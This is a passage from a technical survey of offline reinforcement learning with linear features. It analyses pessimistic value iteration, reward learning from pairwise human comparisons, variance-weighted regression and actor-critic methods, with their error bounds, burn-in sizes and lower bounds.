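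Pessimism can also do worse than the greedy rule. Suppose the running example, with 90 samples on e₁ and 10 on e₂, has true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. The radius of 3.28 from the section on ridge regression gives penalties of 0.34 and 0.99. Even if all ten rewards on e₂ were 1, its penalised estimate would be below zero, so the pessimistic rule practically always takes e₁ and loses 0.2. The greedy rule takes e₂ in about 85% of datasets and loses 0.03 on average. The theorem for PEVI does not rule this out, since its guarantee is weak when the best action has little data.

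### How the penalty removes the spurious correlation

Suppose that the penalty is a valid error bound, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − (r_h(s,a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)])| ≤ Γ_h(s,a) for all s, a and h at once.

When this event occurs, 0 ≤ ι_h ≤ 2Γ_h everywhere. The lower bound holds because the penalised prediction Q̄_h is at most the true backup of V̂_{h+1}, and the backup is never negative, so raising a negative Q̄_h to zero does not push it above the backup. For the upper bound, the backup is at most H−h+1, so Q̄_h is too, and the upper truncation never changes it. Hence Q̂_h ≥ Q̄_h. The error of the fit is at most Γ_h and the penalty is Γ_h, so Q̄_h is at most 2Γ_h below the backup.

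The spurious correlation is now at most zero, and so is the optimisation error. Only the intrinsic uncertainty remains:

V_1* − V_1^π̂ ≤ 2·Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)].

Without the penalty, a valid error bound gives only |ι_h| ≤ Γ_h, and the same identity yields

V_1* − V_1^π̂ ≤ Σ_h E_π̂[Γ_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h].

With the penalty, the error bound therefore includes the uncertainty along the best policy's path twice and no longer includes the uncertainty along the learned policy's path. This helps when the learned policy could end up in poorly covered states, but not when the data covers every direction well. In that case the unpenalised algorithm's error bound is smaller by a factor of √d, because the penalty enlarges β, as the next section explains.

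The proof never uses the fact that π* is optimal, so the bound holds simultaneously for every policy in place of π*. If the best policy has poor coverage, the learned policy still competes with the best of the well-covered ones. The learned policy can also do better than the behaviour policy. For example, if 1% of 100,000 episodes follow the best path and the rest follow a poor one, the bound depends only on those 1,000 episodes.

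The other result is that the algorithm's estimate V̂_1 is a lower bound on the true value of the learned policy π̂ when the error bound holds, because V̂_1 − V_1^π̂ = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] ≤ 0. Steier argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence level, that it improves on current practice. A V̂_1 above an upper confidence limit for the average recorded return would be such a certificate.

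### The theorem and its rates

For a linear MDP, Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the penalty is a valid error bound with λ = 1 and β = c·dH·√ζ, where ζ = log(2dHK/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every initial state,

V_1* − V_1^π̂ ≤ 2β·Σ_h E_π*[‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}].

The theorem requires no coverage, but the bound is large if coverage is poor. The radius is of order dH instead of H√d because V̂_{h+1} depends on the same data as the regression. The next section describes how data splitting and other methods remove the extra factor of √d.

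As printed, the proof needs c² ≥ 144 + 32·log(64c²), so the constant c in β must be at least about 22. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality also gives φᵀŵ_h ≤ H√K·‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}, so whenever β exceeds H√K the penalty is larger than any possible prediction. Every estimate is then truncated to zero, and the algorithm chooses actions arbitrarily. For d = H = 10 and δ = 0.05, this happens for every dataset with fewer than about a million episodes. Using PEVI on a dataset of ordinary size therefore requires a smaller β and another argument that the penalty is still valid.

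The rate follows from the theorem and the bound on the expected norm in the section on coverage, √(dC/K), where C is the best policy's relative condition number up to a constant factor. Multiplying by 2β and summing over H steps gives

V_1* − V_1^π̂ ≤ 2c·d^{3/2}H²·√(Cζ/K).

If the covariance Σ_π* of the best policy's features has rank r at every step, the bound becomes 2c·dH²·√(rCζ/K). For bounded r and C, this is the rate dH²/√K. The bound can also be smaller when Σ_π* has full rank but its eigenvalues decay quickly. If the eigenvalues are λ_1, …, λ_d, the expected norm is at most √( Σ_j λ_j/(1 + Kλ_j/C) ). With d = 100, K = 10,000, C = 1 and eigenvalues ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the sum is about 12.8/K instead of 100/K, almost the same as for a policy of rank 13.

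Jin, Yang and Wang's guarantee holds for every initial state, so they need C to be bounded for each one separately. To bound the loss averaged over initial states, the data only needs to cover the average covariance.

A second corollary gives the same bound, d^{3/2}H²/√K, when the behaviour policy covers all directions, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of its feature covariance matrix is at least a constant times 1/d. The corollary requires K to be of order d·log(dH/δ), but the printed proof needs order d² because it bounds the deviation of the whole covariance matrix. The stated condition is still right, because the matrix Chernoff bound from the section on coverage can replace that step. The paper also compares this rate with Duan and Wang's evaluation error, which it gives as H²/√K, but their rate in episodes is H^{3/2}/√K.

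### What the lower bound leaves open

Some loss is unavoidable because the data may not show which action is better. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that for every algorithm there are a linear MDP and a dataset for which

E[ (V_1* − V_1^π̂) / Σ_h E_π*‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} ] ≥ c′,

where c′ is an absolute constant. In the construction, the first action leads to either a good state, which pays 1 at each of the remaining H−1 steps, or a bad state, which pays nothing. Later actions have no effect. Action 1 is slightly more likely to reach the good state in one version of the problem, and action 2 in the other.

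Suppose that K/2 episodes start with each of the two actions, and that the actions' probabilities of success are close to ½ and differ by 1/(2√K). The distributions of the data in the two versions then overlap so much that the error probabilities of any rule for telling the versions apart add up to at least about ½. The expected loss in one of the versions is therefore at least about (H−1)/(8√K). The sum of expected norms is about √2·H/√K, so the ratio of the loss to this sum is bounded below by a constant.

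The upper bound allows a ratio of 2β, so the two results differ by a factor of order dH and a logarithm. They depend in the same way on K and on the expected norm along the best policy's path. The lower bound contains no explicit d because its difficulty comes from a choice between two actions, however many features there are. The abstract calls pessimism minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon. PEVI does not meet Che's stricter standard, which requires the upper and lower bounds to match.

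### What the value functions must satisfy

PEVI subtracts an elliptical norm from its linear value estimates, which makes V̂_{h+1} a maximum over actions of a linear function minus that norm. Bellman completeness guarantees a linear backup only for maxima of linear functions, so the proof for PEVI needs the stronger linear MDP assumption.

Other forms of pessimism avoid this. The actor-critic algorithm of Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill keeps every estimate linear and finds the lowest value of the current policy that is consistent with the confidence sets for the weights. This is also why its bound contains the norm of the mean feature.

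Che collects results on which assumptions make it possible to learn a policy with a loss of at most ε from a number of samples that is polynomial in d, H, the number of actions and 1/ε. When the data covers only the policy to compete with, a linear MDP is enough. Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that Bellman completeness with linear, deterministic rewards is also enough. If only one policy has a realizable value function, coverage of a single policy is not enough, even with complete episodes.

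Linear realizability and a bounded concentrability coefficient, the conditions Steier gives for a guarantee on pessimistic Q-learning, are not sufficient in general if read literally. Che's table includes a hardness result for independent transitions under stronger conditions, namely linear Q-functions for all policies and coverage of all policies. Steier probably means a linear MDP, because the summary uses "linear realizability" for an online algorithm whose analysis assumes one. Steier also lists misspecified function classes among the open problems of offline learning. Misspecification matters for PEVI because more data shrinks the penalty but not the error from a nonlinear backup, so the penalty eventually stops being a valid bound.

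*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a Bayesian posterior instead of an explicit penalty.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In some applications nobody records rewards, and people only state which of two actions they prefer. This is a common way to train language models, where the state is a prompt and the actions are possible responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the one-step case with a linear reward φ(s,a)ᵀθ. The probability that a person prefers a to a′ is

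1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)), where x = φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′).

The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is a logistic regression on the feature differences x_i. Let Λ = Σ_i x_ix_iᵀ + λI be the matrix of n comparisons. If the compared pairs do not depend on earlier answers and ‖θ‖ ≤ B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Λ ≤ β, with β = C′·√( (d + log(1/δ))/γ² + λB² ),

where C′ is an absolute constant. There is no factor of log n, as in the fixed-design bounds for rewards.

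The quantity γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The slope is small where one action is much better, because people almost always prefer that action and their answers give little information about the size of the difference. The lemma states γ = 1/(2 + e^{−B} + e^{B}) for features of length at most 1, but its proof gives 2B instead of B in the exponents, since a difference of two features can have length 2. With 2B, the factor 1/γ in the radius is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 22,000 for B = 5.

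An estimate θ̂ can be accurate in the Λ norm and still lead to a poor choice of action. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state, four actions and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), where the third entry only makes the weights sum to zero.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contains n−1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one comparison of a₂ with a₃. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first weight. With probability 1/(1+e) ≈ 0.27, the person prefers a₂ to a₃ although a₂ is worse. The estimate of the first weight is then positive, so the greedy rule takes a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ cannot reduce the expected loss, which the paper proves is at least 0.1 for every n > 1 and which is about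 0.27 for large n.

The pessimistic rule scores each action by the lowest reward consistent with the confidence set. When the confidence bound holds, its estimates for a₁ and a₂ are no higher than their true rewards, which are negative, while its estimate for a₃ is exactly zero. It therefore takes a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1. Once n is large enough for the penalty on a₄ to fall below its estimated reward, the loss is zero. The paper simulates this example with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions for each n. As the theory predicts, the error of θ̂ shrinks in the norm of the data, the greedy policy stays poor, and the loss of the pessimistic policy vanishes. Because the simulation uses the example from the proof, it checks the theory but does not show how often such data occurs in practice.

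With many states, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues penalises the average feature of a whole policy. It chooses the π that maximises

(φ̄_π − v)ᵀθ̂ − β‖φ̄_π − v‖_{Λ⁻¹},

where φ̄_π is the average of φ(s,π(s)) over states and v is a reference vector. The loss is at most 2β‖φ̄_π* − v‖_{Λ⁻¹}. This is the one-step version of the norm of the mean feature. The drawback is computational: the norm of an average does not split into a sum over states, so the algorithm cannot choose the action in each state separately.

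The vector v is necessary because comparisons cover only differences between feature vectors. For two actions with features (1,1) and (1,0), the difference is (0,1). With v = 0 the norm of either action grows without limit as λ shrinks, but with v = (1,0) it stays bounded. The choice of v can also change the pessimistic policy, although the paper describes v as affecting only the coverage term, which is true for the greedy policy. Suppose that the data matrix without the ridge term is diag(0,1), λ = 0.01, β = 0.5, and θ̂ = (0, 0.3). With v = 0 the penalised values of (1,1) and (1,0) are −4.72 and −5, so the pessimistic policy chooses (1,1). With v = (1,0) they are −0.20 and 0, so it chooses (1,0). In effect, v is the policy's default unless the data clearly supports something else. The paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

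Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order L·√(d/n) for problems where ‖φ̄_π*‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ L/√n with λ = 0. For bounded rewards, this matches the upper bound up to constants. Unlike the lower bound for PEVI, it has an explicit factor of √d. The construction has d/3 states with a separate hard choice in each, so the data contain only about 3n/d comparisons for each choice. The factor √d in β is therefore necessary for learning a policy in this setting, although it is unnecessary for evaluating one fixed policy.

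When people rank m responses, an analyst can fit the full ranking model or split each ranking into m(m−1)/2 pairs, as the developers of the language model InstructGPT did. Both methods are consistent. The paper's finite-sample bound is worse for the full model by a factor of order m², but the full model has the smaller asymptotic variance. The full model was also more accurate in simulations with three features and rankings of 4 or 9 items, and its advantage was larger with 9 items.

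These results assume fixed features, but fine-tuning a language model also changes the features. For a nonlinear reward model, the paper's error bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. The paper interprets the common practice of keeping the tuned policy close to the original model as an approximate form of pessimism. It also connects the four-action example to an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as training increases the learned reward.

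When an episode has several steps, people can compare whole trajectories, and the features in Λ become differences between the trajectories' summed features. The guarantee then assumes that the transition probabilities are known. The range of reward differences also grows with H, so 1/γ can grow exponentially with the horizon. If people instead compare single actions by their long-term value Q*, the regression gives a confidence set for Q*. A pessimistic algorithm needs a confidence set for the Q-function of every candidate policy, and Zhu and colleagues left open how to construct these sets.

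## Removing extra factors of dimension and horizon

The theorem for PEVI, the pessimistic value iteration of the previous section, uses a radius β of order dH. A single regression whose noise has a range of H needs a radius of only order H√d. The extra √d comes from using the same episodes at every step, and part of the H comes from assuming that the noise is as large as possible at every step. Several methods remove one or both of these factors, but they need better coverage, larger datasets or more computation.

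### Why the penalty costs a factor of √d

The response at step h is r_i + V̂_{h+1}(s′_i). If V̂_{h+1} were fixed in advance, the difference between this response and the true backup would be noise with mean zero, and the self-normalised inequality would give a radius of order H√d. But PEVI computes V̂_{h+1} from the later steps of the same episodes, and those steps begin in the recorded states s′_i. If by chance unusually many episodes reach some state s′ after step h, the data contain more information about s′, so the penalty there is smaller and V̂_{h+1}(s′) is higher. Overrepresented states therefore tend to have higher estimated values, which biases the average response upwards.

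The proof for PEVI deals with this by a union bound over all functions that V̂_{h+1} could be. Each of them is the maximum over actions of φᵀw − β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}, so a vector of d weights and a d×d matrix describe it completely. There are infinitely many such functions, and the proof replaces them with a finite list that has a member within ε of each one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which treats online learning, bounds the length N of such a list by

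log N ≤ d·log(1 + 4L/ε) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·β²/ε²),

where L is a bound on ‖w‖. The first term counts the weights and the second counts the entries of the matrix. The union bound replaces log(1/δ) in the squared radius with log(N/δ), which is of order d², so β grows from H√d to dH.

The effect is large at ordinary sample sizes. With d = H = 10, K = 10,000, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the noise part of the radius at the first step is about 43 for a function fixed in advance and about 360 for the penalised functions. At a point with a typical elliptical norm of √(d/K) ≈ 0.032, the resulting error bounds are 1.4 and 11.4, the second of which exceeds the largest possible value. Without the penalty, V̂_{h+1} is a maximum of linear functions, so the d² term disappears and the radius is about 93. This is why the unpenalised algorithm has a radius of order H√d when the data covers every direction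 well.

### Using different episodes for each step

A later version of the PEVI paper divides the K episodes into H groups and uses one group for each step. V̂_{h+1} then depends only on the groups for steps h+1 to H, so it is independent of the episodes used in the regression at step h. The proof therefore needs no union bound over value functions, and β falls to order H√d.

With splitting, each regression has only K/H episodes. When the data covers all directions, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) bounds the elliptical norms by √(2d/(cK)) without splitting and √(2dH/(cK)) with it, where c/d is a lower bound on κ, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_b. Splitting changes the overall rate from d^{3/2}H²/√K to dH^{5/2}/√K, so it helps only if H is smaller than d. With d = 100 and H = 10, it reduces the data needed for a given accuracy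 by a factor of 10.

Alternating between two groups would not be enough, because V̂_{h+1} depends on V̂_{h+2}, which would come from the same group as the regression at step h. If an experimenter adjusted the behaviour policy during data collection, the order of the groups also matters, and the earliest episodes should go to step H and the latest to step 1. Each V̂_{h+1} then depends only on earlier episodes, so the noise in the later ones still has mean zero.

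### Comparing with the optimal value function

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, keep all the episodes at every step and change only the proof. The regression is linear in its responses, so its error for V̂_{h+1} is the sum of two errors:

- the error it would make if the responses contained the optimal value V*_{h+1},
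- the error it would make in predicting the difference V̂_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}.

V* depends on the decision process and not on the data, so the first error needs no union bound and has a radius of order H√d. The second error does need one, which multiplies its radius by √d. But the difference is small, so its noise is small too. If κ > 0, the elliptical norm of every feature vector is at most about 1/√(κK). Adding the penalties over H steps gives

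|V̂_{h+1}(s) − V*_{h+1}(s)| ≲ √d·H²/√(κK) for every state s.

The proof establishes this by backward induction from the last step. The second error therefore has a radius of order d√d·H²/√(κK), which is below the first radius, H√d, once K is at least of order d²H²/κ.

The resulting algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV, is PEVI with β smaller by a factor of √d. It does not need to estimate V*, which appears only in the proof. With d = H = 10 and the best possible coverage, κ = 1/d, the burn-in is 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

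This improvement requires the assumption κ > 0, which PEVI does not need. Under full coverage, even the unpenalised algorithm has a radius of order H√d, without this burn-in. LinPEVI-ADV improves on this with a bound that contains only the norms along the path of π*, which can be much smaller than the worst-case norm 1/√(κK) if the data concentrates on the state-action pairs π* visits.

### Weighting the samples by their noise

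The radius H√d still comes from assuming that the noise in every response has a range of H. When a policy's actions are deterministic, the conditional variances of the next value add up to at most H²/4 over an episode, by the same fact that gives the tabular bound in the section on evaluation. Their average over the steps is therefore at most H/4, although a single one can be as large as H²/4.

To use this, the regression divides each squared residual by an estimate of its variance:

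minimise Σ_i (r_i + V̂_{h+1}(s′_i) − φ_iᵀw)²/σ̂_i² + λ‖w‖².

The empirical covariance matrix becomes W_h = Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ/σ̂_i² + λI. Dividing by σ̂_i gives the noise a variance of about 1, and a Bernstein-type self-normalised inequality, which uses the variance instead of the range, then gives β of order √d. The factor H moves from β into W_h. Since σ̂_i² ≤ H², the new penalty is at most of the same order as the old one if λ = 1/H².

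For example, suppose d = 2 and values lie between 0 and 10. A pair with feature e₁ leads to a state worth 0 or 2, each with probability ½, and a pair with feature e₂ leads to a state worth 8 or 10, each with probability ½. In a linear MDP, a pair with feature (½, ½) then leads to each of the four states with probability ¼, so its next value has variance 17, compared with 1 for the other two pairs. Let the data contain 100 samples of e₁, 100 of e₂ and 800 of the mixed pair. Without weights (and with λ = 0), the standard error of the mixed pair's estimated next value is 0.117. With weights it is 0.064, and the unweighted estimate would need 3.4 times as much data to match this. About 80% of the information in the weighted estimate comes from the 200 samples of the other two pairs. With one-hot features, samples of one pair give no information about another, so the weights barely change the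 estimates and only make the error bounds narrower.

The variance must be estimated from the data. In a linear MDP, the expected next value and the expected square of the next value are both linear in φ, so two more ridge regressions estimate them, with V̂_{h+1}(s′) and V̂_{h+1}(s′)² as responses. The variance estimate is the second prediction minus the square of the first. All the methods below replace variance estimates below 1 with 1 or a similar constant.

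*Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use this weighting in offline learning, for evaluating a fixed policy. Its error bound is of order Σ_h ‖ν_h‖/√K, with no explicit d or H, where ν_h is the target policy's mean feature at step h and the norm uses the inverse of the weighted population covariance. Duan and Wang's bound for unweighted regression instead uses the largest possible variance, (H−h)², at each step. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the unweighted method became less accurate as H grew. Their theorem assumes that samples at different steps are independent, so the data cannot consist of ordinary episodes. It also assumes that the variances are estimated on a separate half of the data, but they say this only shortens the proof, and they did not split the data in their experiments.

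### The independence gap in VAPVI

Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, combined the weights with pessimism. Their algorithm, VAPVI, subtracts a penalty of C√d·‖φ‖_{W_h⁻¹} + 2H³√d/K. The guarantee is

V₁* − V₁^π̂ ≲ √d·Σ_h E_π*[‖φ‖_{W_h⁻¹}] + 2H⁴√d/K,

where the weights in W_h now use the true variance of V*_{h+1}. The theorem requires K to exceed the largest of four thresholds, κ > 0, and √d > ξ. Here ξ is the largest possible ratio of the noise to its standard deviation (or to 1, if the standard deviation is smaller), over all value functions between 0 and H.

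The condition on ξ can be stricter than the requirement d ≥ H in an earlier online result. Yin and colleagues call it milder because the ratio is usually bounded by a constant, but ξ is the maximum of that ratio, and one rare outcome can make it large. If a transition has a possible outcome with probability 1/H² or less, the function that equals H on this outcome and 0 elsewhere has a standard deviation of at most about 1 and a largest deviation of almost H. The condition then becomes roughly d > H², or about 100 features at H = 10.

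Xiong and colleagues found a more serious problem in the proof. VAPVI computes the variance estimates from V̂_{h+1}, which depends on the same episodes as the regression. The weighted feature vectors φ_i/σ̂_i are therefore not independent across episodes, so neither the concentration bound for the covariance matrix nor the self-normalised inequality applies. The proof is valid if the samples at different steps are independent, as Min and colleagues assume. Xiong and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a behaviour policy plays each episode from its initial state.

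Their own algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV+, avoids the assumption. It runs LinPEVI-ADV on one half of the data, estimates the variances from the result, and subtracts a margin so that with high probability the estimates do not exceed the true variances of V*. It then runs the weighted regressions on the other half, and the proof again compares V̂ with V*. The resulting bound equals the main term of VAPVI's bound.

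The margin is of order dH³/√(κK). It has to be smaller than the variance floor of 1, which gives the burn-in K ≥ d²H⁶/κ. Raising the floor to H would allow a margin of order H and reduce the burn-in to d²H⁴/κ. The worst-case rate in H would not change, because H variances of size H add up to H², the same order as the bound on their sum. But the guarantee would no longer improve for processes with little randomness.

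### How much the weights save

Both papers work out the gain for finitely many states and actions, where the dependence on the horizon falls from H² to H^{3/2}. The argument also works for linear features if we measure coverage by the density ratio R of the best policy. Dividing φ by σ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, up to a constant,

E_π*[‖φ‖_{W_h⁻¹}] ≤ √(E_π*[σ_h²]) · √(E_π*[‖φ/σ_h‖²_{W_h⁻¹}]) ≤ √(E_π*[σ_h²]) · √(dR/K).

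The variances σ_h², floored at 1, sum to at most H + H²/4 over the episode. Applying the inequality again bounds the sum over h by √(H·(H + H²/4))·√(dR/K), which is of order H^{3/2}√(dR/K). Multiplying by β = √d gives the rate dH^{3/2}√(R/K). The relative condition number C cannot simply replace R here, because the weighting changes both covariance matrices.

The saving can be larger if the transitions are deterministic, because every σ_h is then at its floor of 1 and the rate becomes dH√(C/K). Yin and colleagues state a faster rate of order 1/K for this case, but only for an idealised version without the floor.

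For non-negative features, a variant called VAPVI-Improved replaces the expected norm with the norm of the mean feature. With S states, A actions and a best policy whose density ratio is at most R, the leading terms are

- √(H³RS²A/K) for VAPVI,
- √(H³RSA/K) for VAPVI-Improved,
- √(H³RS/K) for the best possible method.

Even the improved algorithm is therefore off by √A in the tabular case.

All of these weighted methods assume κ > 0. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the problem does not require this assumption, but say that variance information seems hard to use without it. An agent that can also collect new episodes could fill the gaps in the data. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies learning from both offline data and new episodes when transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known models.

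### Pessimism without a penalty on each action

Since the d² in log N comes from the matrix in the penalty, another remedy is to leave the penalty out of the value function. The actor-critic algorithm PACLE of Zanette and colleagues does this by shifting the weights. For a given policy π, its critic looks for weight vectors w_1, …, w_H that minimise the estimated value at the initial state, subject to

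w_h = ŵ_h(w_{h+1}) + ξ_h, ‖ξ_h‖_{Λ_h} ≤ α_h.

Here ŵ_h(w_{h+1}) is the ridge estimate with responses based on w_{h+1}, and ξ_h is a shift that the confidence set allows. The problem is a second-order cone programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The actor then adds a multiple of the critic's weights to its own parameters θ. Its softmax policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(φ(s,a)ᵀθ). The output is a random mixture of the policies from all T rounds.

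Every value function in this procedure is an average of linear functions under a softmax policy, so 2d numbers describe it. The union bound adds only a term of order d, and α_h is of order √d for values of at most 1, or H√d on the scale used here. The bound contains the norm of the mean feature, which is at most √(C/K), so the rate is √d·H²√(C/K). The bound needs no minimum sample size, and completeness for the backups T_h^π is enough.

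The first drawback is computation. After T rounds, the optimisation error is at most 4H√(log A/T) when values are at most 1. With H = 10 and A = 20, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.05 only after about 1.9 million rounds, each with its own cone programme. The number of actions must also be finite, whereas PEVI allows infinitely many as long as one can compute the maximum over them. The second drawback is that nobody has added variance weights to this method, so its rate keeps the factor H².

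*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to general function classes and discounted rewards. For each policy π, the algorithm keeps every function f in the class whose estimated Bellman error is small. The squared error of f against its own backup includes noise from the random next state, so the algorithm subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same regression targets. The pessimistic value of π is the lowest value that any remaining function gives it at the initial state, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

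For linear functions, the estimated Bellman error with N transitions is (1/N)·(w − ŵ(w))ᵀ(Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ)(w − ŵ(w)), where ŵ(w) is the least-squares fit to the responses based on w. Bounding this quantity gives an elliptical confidence set of the same kind as PACLE's. The threshold in their theorem corresponds to a radius of order √d/(1−γ), and the rate is d/(1−γ)²·√(C/N). The theorem uses the expected norm, which can be √d times the norm of the mean feature.

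This algorithm is impractical because it would have to evaluate every policy in the class. Xie and colleagues also give a tractable version, PSPI, with softmax updates like those of PACLE. Its error shrinks only as N^{−1/3} for linear features, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. An earlier version of the paper used greedy policies, but its proof contained an error. Correcting the proof would have added a dependence on the number of actions, so the current version uses softmax policies.

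### A finite set of feature vectors

The remaining √d in β comes from allowing for every direction φ. If only M different feature vectors exist, a bound for M fixed directions is enough. Xiong and colleagues use this in LinPEVI-ADV and obtain a radius of order H·√(log(2H²M/δ)) with λ = 1/d, under the same burn-in of d²H²/κ. (The theorem prints the formula for β without the H, but the H appears in its error bound and is necessary because the noise has a range of H.)

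The comparison with V* is needed because, given the features at step h, the noise in responses based on V* is independent across episodes. This independence fails for V̂, since conditioning on the features of all episodes changes the distribution of the noise. The data must also come from a fixed behaviour policy, as for all the fixed-design bounds.

The gain from replacing √d with √(log M), where M is the number of feature vectors, depends on how log M compares with d. For d = 100 and a million feature vectors, √(log M) is about 3.7, while √d is 10. For d = 10, the two are equal at about 22,000 feature vectors, so there is little to gain. One-hot features benefit the most because M = d.

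### Lower bounds

Xiong and colleagues prove that the main term of LinPEVI-ADV+ is optimal up to constants and logarithms in the worst case. If K is at least of order d⁴, there are a class of linear MDPs and a dataset such that every algorithm loses at least

c·√d·Σ_h E_π*[‖φ‖_{W_h⁻¹}]

on some member of the class. Unlike the lower bound for PEVI in the previous section, this one contains √d. It does not contradict the result for finite feature sets, where √(log M) takes the place of √d, but the two are compatible only if the number of feature vectors in the hard examples grows exponentially with d.

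Zanette et al. and Yin et al. give similar lower bounds that use the norm of the mean feature, which is never larger. The bound of Zanette et al. holds for values of at most 1 and at least 2d³H³ transitions, which is 200,000 episodes at d = H = 10. The bound of Yin et al. holds for K of order d³. At the same d and H, the lower bound with a condition of order d⁴ holds from 10,000 episodes, before constants, whereas the guarantee for LinPEVI-ADV+, the matching algorithm, starts at a billion. In between, only the lower bound applies.

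### The methods side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. C and R refer to the best policy, and the rates are stated assuming that neither changes with d or H.

| Method | Assumptions | β | Error rate | Burn-in (episodes) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI | linear MDP | dH | d^{3/2}H²√(C/K) | none | one ridge regression per step |
| PEVI with data splitting | linear MDP | √d·H | dH^{5/2}√(C/K) | none | as PEVI |
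| LinPEVI-ADV | linear MDP, κ > 0 | √d·H | dH²√(C/K) | d²H²/κ | as PEVI |
| LinPEVI-ADV, M feature vectors | linear MDP, κ > 0 | H√(log M) | √d·H²√(C·log M/K) | d²H²/κ | as PEVI |
| VAPVI | linear MDP, κ > 0, √d > ξ, independent steps | √d, with weights | dH^{3/2}√(R/K) | largest of four thresholds | three regressions per step |
| LinPEVI-ADV+ | linear MDP, κ > 0 | √d, with weights | dH^{3/2}√(R/K) | d²H⁶/κ | PEVI twice, plus variance regressions |
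| Bellman-consistent pessimism | completeness, discounted rewards | √d/(1−γ) | d/(1−γ)²·√(C/N) | none | search over all policies |
| PACLE | completeness, finitely many actions | √d·H | √d·H²√(C/K) | none | one cone programme per round |

To keep the error constant, K must grow with the square of the numerator of the error bound. Going from 10 to 40 features therefore requires 64 times as much data if the bound scales with d^{3/2}, 16 times as much if it scales with d, and 4 times as much if it scales with √d. Doubling the horizon requires 32 times as much data if the bound scales with H^{5/2}, 16 times as much with H², and 8 times as much with H^{3/2}.

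The burn-in can matter more than the rate. Because κ ≤ 1/d, the last burn-in in the table is at least d³H⁶, or 10⁹ episodes at d = H = 10. With that many episodes and C = 1, the rate is dH²/√K ≈ 0.03 for LinPEVI-ADV and about 0.01 for LinPEVI-ADV+, where values range from 0 to 10. The proven advantage of variance weighting therefore begins only when the simpler method already guarantees an error of about 0.3% of the range. The weights may well help with far less data, but these theorems do not show it.

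The guarantee for LinPEVI-ADV applies only from 100,000 episodes. At that size, the rates are 10 for PEVI (the whole range of possible values), 3.2 for LinPEVI-ADV and 1 for PACLE. PACLE has the strongest guarantee in the table for datasets of this size, if the number of actions is finite and the computation is feasible.

Online algorithms improved in the same two ways. *Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations* (2025) reports a total loss of √(d³H³T) for the first algorithm for linear MDPs and d√(H³T) for the later one that matches the lower bound. These formulas don't show the improvement in H because, in the original results, T counts steps for the first algorithm and episodes for the second. Over K episodes, the loss fell from d^{3/2}H²√K to dH^{3/2}√K, so the average loss per episode has the same two rates as PEVI and LinPEVI-ADV+.

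### Faster rates when one action is clearly better

All these rates shrink as 1/√K because they allow for problems in which two actions are almost equally good. Suppose instead that in every state the best action is better than any suboptimal one by at least Δ in terms of Q*. When the penalties are valid, PEVI's estimates are never above Q*. If they are also nowhere more than e below it, the chosen action a satisfies

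Q*(s,a) ≥ Q̂(s,a) ≥ Q̂(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − e,

where a* is the best action. If e < Δ, the chosen action must be optimal. Under full coverage e is at most about 2βH/√(κK), so the loss is exactly zero once K exceeds 4β²H²/(κΔ²). With β = H√d, d = H = 10, κ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, this is about 4 million episodes before constants and logarithms.

With weaker coverage, e varies from state to state and may exceed Δ in some. A wrong choice is possible only where e ≥ Δ, and the loss there is at most e ≤ e²/Δ. Since e is of order 1/√K, the loss is of order 1/(ΔK). Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2023) prove a rate of this kind in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assuming only that the data covers an optimal policy and allowing it to be collected adaptively. Their algorithm learns a policy from each of many growing initial segments of the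 dataset and uses only actions that the behaviour policy might take. Averaging a loss of order 1/k over segments of k = 1, …, K episodes gives a rate of order (log K)/K.

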